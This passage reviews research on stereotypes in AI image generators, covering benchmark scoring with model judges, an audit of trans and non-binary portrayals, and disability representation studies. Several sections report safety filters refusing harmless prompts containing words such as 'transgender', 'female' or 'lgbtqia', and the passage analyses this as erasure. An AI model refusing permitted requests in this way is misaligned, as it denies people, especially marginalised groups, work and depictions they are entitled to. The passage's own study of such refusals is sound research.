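The 97% is close to inevitable, because these are scenes in which Qwen-Image drew the stereotype without being asked, and the 54% is no lower than in the other rows. The last column is more informative than the contrast between those two figures. When a request fails, the picture usually shows neither attribute if the default is weak, and the stereotype if the default is strong. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture Dai and colleagues sampled. The effect was larger in Stable Diffusion 3, where 48% of such requests produced the stereotype when the model's own default was strongest. Users who notice a stereotype therefore can't always correct it by rewording the prompt.

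On the 0-to-5 scale, the neutral pictures averaged 3.49 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2, 3.39 for Qwen-Image, 3.22 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.16 for Google's Nano Banana 2. Nano Banana 2's lower score is hard to interpret because the model returned no picture for 21% of requests, including 44% of those about race. One prompt it refused on every attempt only described a bartender who had taken an order. Dai and colleagues also had a third judge, InternVL3, score 297 triplets for which every generator had returned at least one picture. It gave scores about half as high and ranked Stable Diffusion 3 lowest instead of Nano Banana 2. The choice of judge affected the scores far more than the choice of generator did.

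### Scenes chosen for their bias

The 52% is not a rate for ordinary prompts, because Dai and colleagues selected scenes in which Qwen-Image had already leaned towards the stereotype. Their check with new seeds allows a rough correction. On new pictures, 61% of the kept triplets leaned that way, compared with 9% of the rejected ones. Since 39% of the candidates were kept, the share among all candidates is about

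0.39 × 61% + 0.61 × 9% ≈ 29%

Even this describes only scenes derived from recorded stereotypes, and people who type prompts for their own purposes mostly ask for other things.

The neutral prompts also often contain hints. In a check of 300 candidates, another language model classified only 37% of the neutral scenes as having no cue towards either side. When a scene hinted at the stereotype, the pictures leaned further towards it than those from a bare "a photo of" prompt. Part of what the benchmark counts as a default is therefore a response to the prompt's wording.

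Selecting for bias makes sense when the aim is to find faults. *MINETHEGAP* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) automates the search. A language model generates prompts, software scores how far the resulting images fall short of each prompt's plausible interpretations, and the prompts with the worst scores become the starting point for the next round. This produces a list of problems for developers to examine but does not show how often users encounter them.

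A list of recorded stereotypes also limits what developers can repair. Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite the neutral prompts to reduce stereotyping, and scored the new pictures from 0 to 100 for matching the original scene while showing less of the stereotype. The score rose by 8.6 points when the model was told which stereotype the prompt evoked. It fell by 0.8 points when the model was not told, and by 1.2 when it was given the stereotype from the most similar other prompt. The gain also depended on the judge, and was not significant when InternVL3 did the scoring.

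### Attributes that a picture cannot show

One of the benchmark's disability triplets shows a person at a birthday party playing with balloons and toy cars. Its explicit prompts specify a person "with autism" or "without autism". A viewer cannot tell from a face or posture which of the two a picture shows, so the judge can only answer "neither" or guess.

Dai and colleagues call this problem a lack of recoverability and tested for it in two ways. If the generator can draw an attribute and the judge can recognise it, both explicit prompts should succeed on the same seed. The judge should also rarely answer "neither" for neutral pictures. The table gives Qwen3-VL's results alongside Krippendorff's alpha for the human raters' stereotype scores. Race has two rows because the two source datasets define it differently.

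| Type of stereotype | Triplets | Both requests succeed | "Neither" for neutral pictures | Human agreement (alpha) | Triplets rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 37 | 57% | 39% | 0.41 | 4 |
| Gender | 370 | 53% | 27% | 0.65 | 23 |
| Race (CrowS-Pairs) | 66 | 44% | 50% | 0.56 | 6 |
| Profession | 698 | 41% | 34% | 0.51 | 28 |
| Race (StereoSet) | 428 | 35% | 52% | 0.60 | 21 |
| Religion | 67 | 20% | 55% | 0.46 | 6 |
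| Socioeconomic status | 73 | 12% | 72% | 0.42 | 6 |
| Sexual orientation | 25 | 8% | 91% | 0.66 | 1 |
| Nationality | 35 | 7% | 86% | 0.11 | 2 |
| Disability | 18 | 6% | 87% | 0.37 | 3 |

Socioeconomic status, sexual orientation, nationality and disability fail both tests, even with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For these types, a low default rate does not show that a generator avoids the stereotype. If the judge answers "neither" for 87% of the neutral disability pictures, the default rate can't exceed 13%, however the generator portrays disabled people. Dai and colleagues keep these 151 triplets as diagnostic cases and advise reporting them separately.

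The selection step had already removed most of the disability material. CrowS-Pairs has 60 pairs about disability, and only 18 of them produced a lean that at least one judge detected. If Dai and colleagues had required both judges to detect it, three would have remained. A benchmark built this way is therefore least useful for the groups whose stereotypes are hardest to detect.

Passing the recoverability test isn't always desirable either. Another triplet asks for "a gay man" and "a straight man" painting on a canvas. A generator can pass on both requests only by making the two men look different, for instance by giving one a rainbow flag or a flamboyant shirt. A generator that draws them alike fails, although many viewers would prefer that result. A pair of pictures that passes might do the harm that Katzman and colleagues call reifying, which means treating a social category as natural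 and visible.

### Where model judges and people differ

Across the 300 pictures that people rated, the judges' scores correlated with the average human score at 0.76 for Qwen3-VL and 0.78 for Gemma-4. These figures mostly reflect the easily visible types. For StereoSet's race triplets, gender, profession and age together, the correlation was 0.84 for both judges. For the remaining types, it was 0.51 for Qwen3-VL and 0.60 for Gemma-4.

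In individual cases, the judges scored pictures both too low and too high. For a neutral prompt about someone driving a golf cart to help a guest at a resort, the raters gave the picture 4.25 out of 5 and Qwen3-VL gave it 0. Dai and colleagues think the raters noticed the racial meaning of a service worker in that setting, which a check of separate visible features can miss. The raters gave 0.42 to a picture of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall because it countered a stereotype about men, but both judges gave it 4, apparently because they treated the trophies as a sign of masculinity.

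Agreement between models would not have exposed these errors. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reports that its main judge had 82% agreement with Llama-3.2 and 91% with InternVL3, and concludes from this that the method reliably captures gender, ethnicity, age and appearance. That may be right for these kinds of attributes, but when Dai and colleagues used InternVL3 to score how stereotypical a picture was, its scores correlated with the human average at only 0.46.

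### Invisible, or not a shared idea

Human agreement fell from 0.65 for gender to 0.37 for disability. Disability may not have been visible in the pictures, so the raters had no evidence to judge by. Or the raters may not have shared a concept of the stereotype, in which case they would have disagreed even about a clear picture.

Invisibility can lower alpha even if the raters are as consistent as before. For numerical scores, alpha is roughly

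variation between pictures / (variation between pictures + variation between raters)

where the last term is how much raters differ about the same picture. If the two kinds of variation are 2 and 1, alpha is 0.67. If the generator draws all three birthday parties alike, the variation between pictures might fall to 0.5, and alpha would drop to 0.33 with no change in the raters' behaviour.

There is good evidence that many stereotypes are hard to show in a picture. For *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) had three annotators judge whether each of 1,994 attributes from a collection of stereotypes about nationalities could be depicted. All three agreed that only 385 (19%) could be, including "sombrero" but not "attractive". Jha and colleagues then audited only the visible attributes, which made their labels more dependable but left most of the recorded attributes untested.

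Two other studies found that people also disagree about written stereotypes, where the cause can't be that an attribute is invisible in a picture. For *AmchiBias* (2026), a study of stereotypes in the Indian state of Goa, three native Goans from different regions and religious communities judged whether written associations, such as a group being "clannish", were recognised stereotypes in Goan society. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.446, and the study attributes the disagreement to their different backgrounds. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025) reports that raters gave identical scores to about 40% of written pairs of a nationality and an attribute, and that they agreed most about sports.

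The IMPLICIT-Bench figures aren't enough to determine which explanation applies to disability. Disability's 0.37 is based on three triplets, and nationality's 0.11 on two. Age is one of the most recoverable types, yet its alpha of 0.41 is about the same as socioeconomic status's, which suggests that visibility isn't the only factor. The volunteers' answers about whether each association is a real stereotype could help, because if raters agree on that but not on the pictures, the problem is probably visibility. Dai and colleagues report those answers only for all types combined.

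They also excluded a thirteenth rater, whose scores correlated with the others' at about 0.3, below a threshold of 0.4 set in advance. This is sensible if the rater was careless, but if the rater had a different idea of what the stereotypes were, the exclusion removed evidence of the kind of disagreement in question.

Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* that a record of a stereotype should state who holds the belief and in what context, as well as the group and the attribute, because people in different regions know different stereotypes about the same group. Without this information, an auditor can't tell whether two raters disagree about a picture or are each describing their own society correctly. The volunteers for IMPLICIT-Bench came from a research group at an Australian university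 and judged stereotypes that American crowdworkers had written down.

The two explanations also overlap, because what viewers see depends partly on what they expect. Dai and colleagues' judges could seldom tell rich people from poor people, but Jha and colleagues' annotators, who lived in the United States, saw "poor" in about half of the pictures of Bangladeshis. Some of those pictures may have shown clear signs of poverty, and others clothes or streets that a viewer in Dhaka would find ordinary.

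If an attribute is invisible, the auditor has to look for harm elsewhere in the picture, such as in the setting or in what other people are doing, because more raters won't make the attribute measurable. If the raters lack a shared concept, the auditor needs to find out whose concept matters before writing the scoring rules. The disability benchmark INCLUDE-BENCH started with focus groups for this purpose, and other researchers have trained model judges on ratings from the communities portrayed.

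## Trans and non-binary people: auditing where no categories existed

When image generators became widely available in 2022, there was no agreed account of what makes a picture of a trans or non-binary person harmful, so auditors had no list of things to count. Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) created such a list in *Stereotypes and Smut*. They compared generated pictures of cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth, with pictures of people whose gender doesn't match it. They then asked some non-cisgender people what they feared and wanted from the technology.

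### From a first look to a list

In the summer of 2022, people were making about 50,000 pictures a day with DALL·E mini, a free image generator, and some users posted the ones that looked prejudiced. Ungless and colleagues informally tested it with words for non-cisgender identities. Many of the pictures looked like cartoons, often with figures in the colours of a pride flag, and nearly everyone in them was white. The researchers worried that the cartoon style could reinforce the belief that these identities aren't real.

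They combined these impressions with research on dehumanisation (the portrayal of people as less than human) and related prejudices. From this, they developed questions that an annotator could answer about any picture.

| Question | Main reason for asking it |
|---|---|
| How photorealistic is the picture? | Many of the first pictures looked like cartoons |
| Does it contain flags, symbols or text? | Flags and symbols often appeared with people or in place of them |
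| How many people does it show? | Some identities tended to come out as pairs |
| Does it show a person at all? | Dehumanisation can mean treating a group as objects |
| Is a face clearly visible? | Recognisable faces make people seem more human |
| Is there implied nudity? | People often fetishise trans and non-binary people, and the web holds a lot of "trans porn" |
| Is anyone non-white? | Training data probably contains few non-cisgender people of colour |

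The systematic audit used 231 prompts built from ten templates. Five templates were plain, such as "A transgender person", and five were adapted from real commercial-style captions, such as "Transgender person at a corporate event". The identity words included "nonbinary", "queer" and "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous North Americans use for their gender. Prompts without an identity word, such as "A woman", served as the comparison because most people assume that an unlabelled woman is cisgender. Four images per prompt from each of DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 would total 2,772.

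### What they noticed before counting

All three generators handled "two-spirit" poorly. They often drew two people, apparently from a literal reading of the word, and usually dressed them in an approximation of traditional Indigenous clothing. One person Ungless and colleagues later interviewed feared that generators would show Indigenous non-cisgender people in religious dress and never as ordinary people.

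In the generated images, trans women often had beards or muscular frames. Some trans women do look like this, so no single image is wrong, but it would be harmful if the generator rarely showed them any other way. Establishing that requires counting how often these features appear. The list of questions had no item for this, and Ungless and colleagues recommended adding one in future work.

Ungless and colleagues also noticed that the models blocked some prompts, which questions about the contents of a picture could not have recorded. Stable Diffusion returned a black square and a warning about explicit content for some harmless prompts, including "A woman" and "Transgender man at a corporate event". "Transgender" was the identity most often affected. DALL·E 2 refused several prompts for a portrait of a smiling person stroking a dog when they included "trans", "transgender" or "cisgender",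 but accepted them with only "man", "woman" or "person". Ungless and colleagues suspect that the filter reacted to "stroking" next to a word about trans status.

### What the count added

Six annotators then labelled 984 of the pictures. They found implied nudity in 14% of the pictures for two-spirit prompts and 12% of those for trans prompts, both significantly higher than the rate for prompts with no identity word. Flags appeared in 18% of the pictures for "queer", and symbols or text appeared in 28% of those for non-binary terms. Two-spirit pictures averaged 2.2 on a four-point scale of photorealism, while the comparison pictures averaged 2.7.

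The count also showed nudity in 8% of pictures of explicitly "cisgender" people, which the first look had not shown. Ungless and colleagues think the "gender" inside the word may have triggered it. If so, part of the 12% for trans prompts may come from gender vocabulary in general rather than from an association with trans people. The difference between 12% and 8% is much less striking than the difference between trans prompts and those for unlabelled men and women.

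Several of the differences are also less certain than they look. Ungless and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability (p) of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the identity word had no effect. They report p below .001 for flags with "queer", .009 for nudity with "two-spirit", .016 for nudity with trans terms and .038 for symbols with non-binary terms. They had six groups to compare with the unlabelled one on at least three features, which allows 18 tests. At the usual threshold of .05, 18 tests produce on average

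18 × 0.05 = 0.9

false positives when no real differences exist. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving .0028, and only the result for flags would pass. The test also treats every picture as independent, although pictures from one prompt tend to resemble each other.

The result for flags has a different weakness, which is low agreement between annotators. Two annotators labelled the same extra batch of 100 pictures, and their Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.8 across the questions. It was 1.00 for whether a person was present but only 0.56 for flags. The study did not measure agreement for the other four annotators. Random mistakes about flags would tend to shrink a difference between identities, so the excess for "queer" is probably real, but the 18% is a rough figure. Flags can also mean different things. They appeared in 15% of "Latinx" pictures, and some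 of those may have been national flags.

The annotators came from the authors' institutions in Europe and were keen to make AI more inclusive. They represented a range of genders and cultures, but people who know what an audit is looking for may find more of it. This possible bias matters less for nudity than for judgments such as whether someone is "non-white". The percentages also combine results from three generators, although Ungless and colleagues observed that Stable Diffusion was especially likely to produce nudity in response to "transgender".

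### What the people portrayed wanted

Annotators could record that a picture contained a flag, but not whether anyone minded it. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), a later study of how people of different genders and nationalities experience Stable Diffusion's pictures, criticises earlier audits for ignoring the people the harms might affect. Ungless and colleagues had tried to avoid this by surveying 35 non-cisgender people and interviewing four of them.

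The survey asked whether image generators could harm non-cisgender people, where, and how severely. Thirty-three of the 35 respondents could think of harmful scenarios. Most expected harm in marketing, education and art, and respondents rated its severity 3.3 out of 5 on average. In their written answers, they mentioned deliberate abuse, such as using the generators to make transphobic propaganda or training data for software that recognises trans people, far more often than unintended harm. An audit based on innocent prompts doesn't measure deliberate abuse.

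Respondents then rated seven ways in which a generator might handle words for non-cisgender identities, from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 7 (extremely satisfied).

| Proposal | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Train on more pictures of non-cisgender people | 5.3 |
| Change nothing | 3.5 |
| Draw the picture, with a warning that it might offend | 3.0 |
| Ignore the identity words but add a flag, pin or symbol | 2.8 |
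| Ignore the identity words and explain why in a warning | 2.7 |
| Ignore all words about gender | 2.5 |
| Ignore the identity words | 2.0 |

Every quick fix scored lower than leaving the generator as it was. Respondents objected that ignoring the words would erase trans and non-binary people, and that a warning would imply being trans is offensive. Opinions on the symbol were more divided than its average score suggests. A few people liked it because the generator would no longer have to express identity through someone's looks, so counting every flag as a harm would misrepresent their view.

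The seven proposals did not include refusing to generate an image. Ungless and colleagues infer from the comments about erasure that respondents would have rejected this too, which is reasonable but untested.

The interviews were unstructured, so people could raise wishes that a rating scale would not capture. One interviewee said that "not being represented is a way to quash us". The interviewees asked for community involvement at every step, openness about where training data comes from, and pictures that reflect how people express gender around the world, including in the global south. They also saw possible benefits, such as pictures that match a person's sense of self. Several survey respondents had suggested letting users adjust a finished picture to achieve this.

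All 35 respondents had some familiarity with AI, 30 were white, and 34 lived in North America, Europe or Australia. People who know how generators work may favour solutions that sound feasible, which could explain part of the enthusiasm for more training data. But some respondents worried that a labelled collection of pictures of trans people could be dangerous. None of the four interviewees was a trans woman, although pictures of trans women were among the most troubling in the audit.

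### How filters erase people

A safety filter can lower the rate of nudity an audit measures by blocking pictures of the group being audited. Suppose 100 requests would produce 20 pictures with nudity. A filter that blocks half of these leaves 90 pictures, 10 of them with nudity, so the measured rate falls from 20% to 11%. A filter that blocks all 20 lowers the rate to zero, but a fifth of the requests return nothing. If a generator tends to sexualise trans people, the filter will block requests for them more often than requests for others. Auditors therefore need to report refusals for each identity alongside the rate of nudity.

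In *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) studied refusals with 13 queer artists, who used DALL-E 3 and GPT-4 over five weeks in 2024 and discussed their experiences in workshops. Several artists felt that the filters treated bodies, and queer sexuality in particular, as indecent. One asked how a queer perspective had come to be "not safe for work". Another found that adding women to any scene led to more refusals.

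Taylor and colleagues checked these impressions against the logs. DALL-E 3 had rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 attempts, or 19%. In a statistical model that predicted rejection from the words in the prompt, "female", "lgbtqia" and "multigender" were among the 40 words most strongly tied to rejection, and "male" was among the 40 most strongly tied to acceptance.

This supports the artists' account but can't establish how the filter works. The model used 2,088 words to explain 2,092 attempts, and one artist made 713 of them. "Banana", "condensed" and "milk" also appear on the list of rejected words, which suggests the list partly reflects a few people's projects. A controlled test would change only the identity word and repeat each prompt many times, since DALL-E 3 could accept a prompt once and reject it the next time. Taylor and colleagues warn against treating the analysis as a full audit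 of the filter.

Filtering can also happen before a generator is trained. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examines software that selects captioned pictures from the web for training AI models. The software excluded captions with words such as "transgender", "lesbian" and "gay" at much higher rates than captions with other identity words. Ungless and colleagues' respondents liked the idea of adding more training pictures best, but this would achieve little if filtering then removed them.

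### Could a metric have found this?

If an auditor had skipped the first look and applied a gender-balance metric to the same pictures, the metric would have counted a cartoon figure in the colours of a flag as a man, a woman or a failed detection, regardless of nudity. A generator could have achieved a perfect score while drawing every trans person as a naked cartoon. Auditors have to choose what a metric measures, and they could not have chosen flags, cartoon style or nudity until observation or theory had suggested them.

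This is the main argument for open observation before counting in a poorly theorised domain. In terms of the four levels of measurement, such observation helps supply the missing definition. In this audit, the argument fits flags and cartoon style, which Ungless and colleagues first saw in DALL·E mini's pictures. It fits nudity less well, because they expected that from research on how people treat trans people. Theories about prejudice can therefore suggest what to count even without a theory about pictures.

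Software could also do part of the inspection. Abdel Magid and colleagues' Concept2Concept lists whatever its detector recognises, so it might have reported many flags in the images without being told to look for them. But it probably would not have recognised two figures as a misreading of "two-spirit", and a list of detected objects does not show which ones are harmful or to whom.

A first look can also make the later count less independent than it seems. Ungless and colleagues noticed flags and cartoons in DALL·E mini's pictures and then included that system's pictures in the percentages, so part of the count confirms a pattern in the same system where they first saw it. Reporting DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion separately would have been a fairer test. The count also leaves out anything the first look missed, such as the beards in the pictures of trans women.

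### Newer generators

All three generators in the audit are now obsolete, so its percentages can't be applied to the systems people use today. But later studies have found some of the same problems. In Taylor and colleagues' workshops, two artists made collages from DALL-E 3's pictures of "a queer person". The people in them were mostly young, thin and masculine, and covered in rainbows. A third artist requested "intimacy" 24 times. DALL-E 3 refused five times and never drew a same-sex couple.

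*Exclusive Flux* (Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested Fluxmania V, a variant of the image generator Flux, with 160 pictures per prompt. The prompt "a romantic couple" produced what they classified as a heterosexual couple 97% of the time. Naming an identity helped in some cases. "Gay" produced two men in 79% of pictures, and "lesbian" produced two women in 74%. But "same-sex" still produced a man and a woman in 82.5%, mostly in pornographic scenes, and "non-binary" produced a man and a woman in 85.6%. Across all prompts, 54% of the men in gay couples were partly or fully nude, compared with 15% of the men in heterosexual couples. Different prompts contributed to the two groups, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the scenes.

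The counts of non-binary people are harder to interpret because Vonderhaar and colleagues sorted people by conventional appearance. Two non-binary people who look like a man and a woman would count as a heterosexual couple. Of the people they did classify as non-binary, 97.7% were masculine people in feminine clothes. This may be a stereotype in the generator, but it may also reflect which people the researchers could recognise as non-binary. As Dong and Wang point out, people in generated pictures have only a perceived gender. Any count of non-binary people therefore depends on someone's idea of how non-binary people look.

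Larger automatic counts have the same difficulty. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used an AI model to label 5,675,715 figures in generated pictures. The model labelled only 332 of them "nonbinary", about one in 17,000, which was too few to analyse. The generators may draw almost nobody who looks gender-ambiguous, or the labelling model may hardly ever use the label. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) gives some support to the first explanation, since hand-labelling 15,000 pictures of hospital staff from six open models turned up no androgynous figures.

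*Erasing ‘Ugly’ from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger design than the 2023 audit in some respects. The researchers generated 5,984 pictures of men, women and non-binary people with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, a generator whose developers say they trained it only on pictures without explicit content. Three people rated each of 1,200 pictures. The researchers reported how well the raters agreed on each question and corrected for the number of tests. Agreement (alpha) was 0.67 for age and 0.57 for whether a picture was sexualised, a vaguer question than whether it implied nudity. Raters judged about 22% of the pictures to be sexualised to some degree.

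Dinkar and colleagues conclude that unflattering descriptions, such as "a non-binary person with large ears", produced pictures of non-binary people who looked younger than the women and more sexualised than women from neutral descriptions. This conclusion needs checking because the statistics package they used normally subtracts the first group's average from the second's. If their table follows that convention, both differences are reversed. They also set out to recruit women and non-binary people, but their table of participants lists all 60 as women, so the ratings can't show how non-binary people see these pictures.

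There is little evidence on the newest commercial generators. The benchmark by Dai and colleagues has no type of stereotype specifically about trans people. GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of their requests and Nano Banana 2 for 21%, so a finding about erasure in one may not hold for the other.

*NonbAInary* (2026), which describes an interactive installation of Midjourney portraits, replaces the usual two categories with separate scales for femininity and masculinity, so a portrait can score high on both or low on both. Visitors also consider how closely each portrait matches their own stereotypes of a gender and whether they find it ethically harmful. A portrait of a rainbow-covered "queer person" could offend a viewer but still get a high score if accuracy were the only measure, because it matches the stereotype perfectly.

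## Disability: from focus groups to a benchmark

Separate teams did the qualitative and quantitative work on disability between 2024 and 2026, so readers can compare what disabled people objected to with what researchers later counted. In the audit of trans and non-binary portrayals, one team did the initial review, the count and the survey.

### What disabled people objected to

Mack (2024), in *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, reports on eight focus groups in which 25 people with various disabilities assessed generated pictures of disabled people. They kept seeing the same reductive types, many of which they knew from prejudice in the wider society. The study lists 17 stereotypes. Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, later separated those that a single picture can show from those that appear only across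 a set, such as the disproportionate focus on wheelchairs. They sorted the single-picture stereotypes into four groups:

- Pity: the person looks sad or in pain.
- Extremes: the picture has a superhero, bionic or otherwise exaggerated look.
- Medicine and death: the person is in a medical setting, or the picture suggests an afterlife.
- Faulty equipment: the generator draws a wheelchair or hearing aid wrongly, shows someone misusing it, or shows it instead of the person.

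The focus groups also disliked having to reword prompts repeatedly to get varied results, and suggested that generators show several different pictures for each prompt. This would help with the wheelchair problem, because someone who gets only one picture of a wheelchair user can't tell that nearly all the others would look the same.

Two of Mack's co-authors, Cynthia Bennett and Shaun Kane, then gave participants more control in *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations* (Bennett, Kane and Harrington, 2025). In this study, 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs wrote and edited their own prompts, using their preferred terms and topics. The aim was ecological validity, meaning that the test should resemble everyday use. This approach revealed harms that involved race and class as well as disability. Rewording a prompt, a commonly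 recommended remedy, mostly failed to improve the pictures.

One of the people Mack and colleagues interviewed had the same experience. She once had a blind client who put a finger inside a glass to feel when it was full, and she asked DALL-E 3 for a picture of a blind woman pouring milk this way. Five pictures without the finger made her doubt something she knew to be true, and she remarked, "maybe it's not a thing." A list of stereotypes would not have included this failure, because the problem was a detail missing from the pictures.

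### Whether a disabled person should look disabled

The focus groups disagreed about what good portrayal looks like, and Mack discusses the trade-offs between their views. The 2026 study documents similar disagreements in more detail. Mack and colleagues asked 103 Americans, 35 of whom identified as disabled, how likely they would be to use various DALL-E 3 pictures in a presentation about people with disabilities. They also interviewed ten people who generated their own pictures.

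Some participants wanted disabled people to look unremarkable and do everyday things. Others wanted the disability to be obvious, and a few cared about little else. Among the pictures the researchers had coded as free of stereotypes, the lowest-rated showed a person with bipolar disorder at a grocery store. Participants disliked it mainly because the person did not look disabled enough. A generator can meet that demand only by adding a visible sign of the disorder, which risks a harm that Katzman and colleagues call reifying.

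Participants also disputed some of the researchers' labels. The researchers had coded a picture of a woman with chronic fatigue syndrome at a post office as inviting pity. Several participants thought she looked tired rather than sad and rated the picture highly. One of them, who was disabled, said such errands can feel impossible. An interviewee with post-traumatic stress disorder rejected a peaceful-looking picture and kept generating until she got one with the anger and stress she recognised. The stereotype-checking software flagged that picture as pity, but she disagreed.

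Disabled participants tended to rate the stereotyped pictures lower than other participants did, although the sample was too small for a statistical comparison. An auditor who counted every unhappy face as a harm would follow many disabled people's wishes but override those of others.

The labels also varied in reliability. Two researchers turned the four groups of stereotypes into a codebook and refined it over three rounds. Their Cohen's kappa was between 0.74 and 0.79 for three of the groups. It was 0.37 for medicine and death, even though they agreed on 90% of the pictures. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 84% by chance, which suggests that few of the pictures showed this stereotype.

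Mack and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini as a model judge on 50 pictures, and its answers matched the researchers' labels about 80% of the time. But they had picked only about ten of them for each stereotype, so a judge that always answered "no" could have scored nearly as well. GPT-4o-mini found no stereotypes in 17 of the 40 pictures that contained at least one. When it was wrong, participants who saw its assessment changed their ratings to match it more than half the time.

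### Counting wheelchairs

Quantitative researchers took up the subject soon after the focus groups. *Disability Representations* (Tevissen, 2024) compared several popular image generators and found that most of the disabled people in their images were old, sad and in manual wheelchairs.

Abdel Magid and colleagues set out to scale up Mack's study with Concept2Concept, their method of counting what a detector finds in pictures. They used six prompts, each beginning "A person with". Nearly 100% of the pictures for "a disability" contained a wheelchair, a result that quantified the focus groups' main complaint. "Cerebral palsy" mostly produced young boys, and "a chronic illness" often produced people in hospital beds with their faces covered.

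For "a limb difference", the detector reported shorts, feet and, unexpectedly, sticks. Abdel Magid and colleagues looked at the pictures, saw what seemed to be branches, and guessed that they were badly drawn crutches. They used the count to decide where to look, but had to interpret the pictures to recognise a possible case of faulty equipment.

In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured which disability the models depict by default, comparing whole pictures rather than counting objects in them. They generated 100 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3, then used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures of "a person with a disability" were to those of three specific disabilities. CLIP is a model that gives pictures and texts comparable embeddings, so a picture's embedding is close to that of a caption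 that fits it.

| Similarity to pictures of "a person with a disability" | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility impairment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Deaf person | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Blind person | 0.81 | 0.80 |

In both generators, mobility impairment was closest to the default. Its similarity score exceeded the average of the other two disabilities by 0.09 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.05 for DALL-E 3. Tian and colleagues compared only these three disabilities, which they chose for their visible signs. CLIP similarity also depends on lighting and backgrounds, so a score of 0.90 is harder to interpret than the share of pictures that show wheelchairs.

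### Seventeen generators and 119,680 pictures

The largest count comes from Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, which introduces INCLUDE-BENCH. They held no focus groups themselves but drew on published research, including the studies by Mack and by Bennett and colleagues. Their 352 prompts combine 44 scenes or descriptions with eight ways of describing the person: no disability, "disabled", "impaired", "mobility impaired", "blind", "deaf", "deafblind" and "mute". Some prompts add an age, gender or ethnicity, a place such as a museum, or an activity such as reading. With 20 pictures per prompt from each of 17 generators, the total is

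352 × 20 × 17 = 119,680

Software cropped each picture to the largest person in it and sorted the crops into ten clusters of similar images. Lichtenberg and colleagues then had an AI model write captions and looked for the most common words in each cluster. "Wheelchair" was prominent in two clusters. Their sizes and make-up imply that they contained about 81% of the "mobility impaired" pictures and 73% of the "disabled" ones, but only about 15% of the "impaired" ones. Because a cluster can include pictures without a wheelchair, these are only rough shares of pictures with one, but they suggest that the wheelchair default depends heavily on which general word for disability the user chooses.

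**The appearance ratio** measures how disability changes who appears in a picture. An AI model labelled each person's age, gender and race. For an identity i and a disability group g, the ratio is

R = frequency of i in pictures of group g / frequency of i in pictures with no disability mentioned

Older white women's share of the people in the "mobility impaired" pictures was 19.62 times their share in the pictures with no disability mentioned (R = 19.62). The ratio was 9.37 for older white men and 0.10 for young Asian men.

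A ratio of 19.62 could come from a rise from about 0.5% to 9.8% or from about 4% to 78%, though the second would leave far fewer pictures of anyone else. The ratio also depends on how the generator draws people without a stated disability. If it hardly ever draws older women by default, as Midjourney's pictures of "a person" suggest, even a modest number among disabled people will produce a large ratio. And since disability becomes more common with age, accurate pictures would also give older people a ratio above 1. Lichtenberg and colleagues don't specify a fair ratio, so the figures show a strong association between disability and age but not how much of it is excessive.

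**The diversity score**, called the Vendi score, estimates how many visually distinct kinds of picture a set contains. Software calculates the similarity between every pair of pictures, arranges the results in a matrix, and divides it by the number of pictures. If λ stands for each of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues, the score is

exp(−Σ λ log λ)

A set of identical pictures scores 1, and n pictures with nothing in common score n. Two pictures with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a score of 1.38. The two wheelchair clusters scored 1.96 each, the lowest of the ten, and the most varied cluster scored 2.86. These scores may seem low for thousands of pictures because the similarities came from CLIP, which tends to give pictures of people high values. In Tian and colleagues' study, pictures of blind people still had a similarity of about 0.8 to those of disabled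 people in general.

Lichtenberg and colleagues found that mentioning a disability in the prompt made the generated images less diverse. This fits the focus groups' complaint about repetitive pictures, but adding any adjective would probably cause some of this drop in diversity. The benchmark has no comparison prompts with an unrelated adjective, such as "tall", so it can't separate the effect of mentioning a disability from the effect of adding any adjective. The score also counts all visual variety equally, so a generator could raise it just by varying the colour of wheelchair users' jumpers.

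### Mood and warmth

Sadness and pity in a picture are harder to measure than the presence of a wheelchair, and software can judge them differently from people. In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues used each of their two image generators to make 300 pictures of people with anxiety disorders, depression or bipolar disorder. A VQA model described the overall mood of each picture, and a text classifier labelled the description negative for 99.3% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures and 88.0% of DALL-E 3's.

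Three online evaluators then compared pairs of pictures, one from each generator, and chose the picture with the more negative mood. They chose DALL-E 3's picture in 66 of 93 judgments. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27, and one evaluator accounted for much of the difference. But at least two of the three chose DALL-E 3's picture in 24 of the 31 comparisons, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

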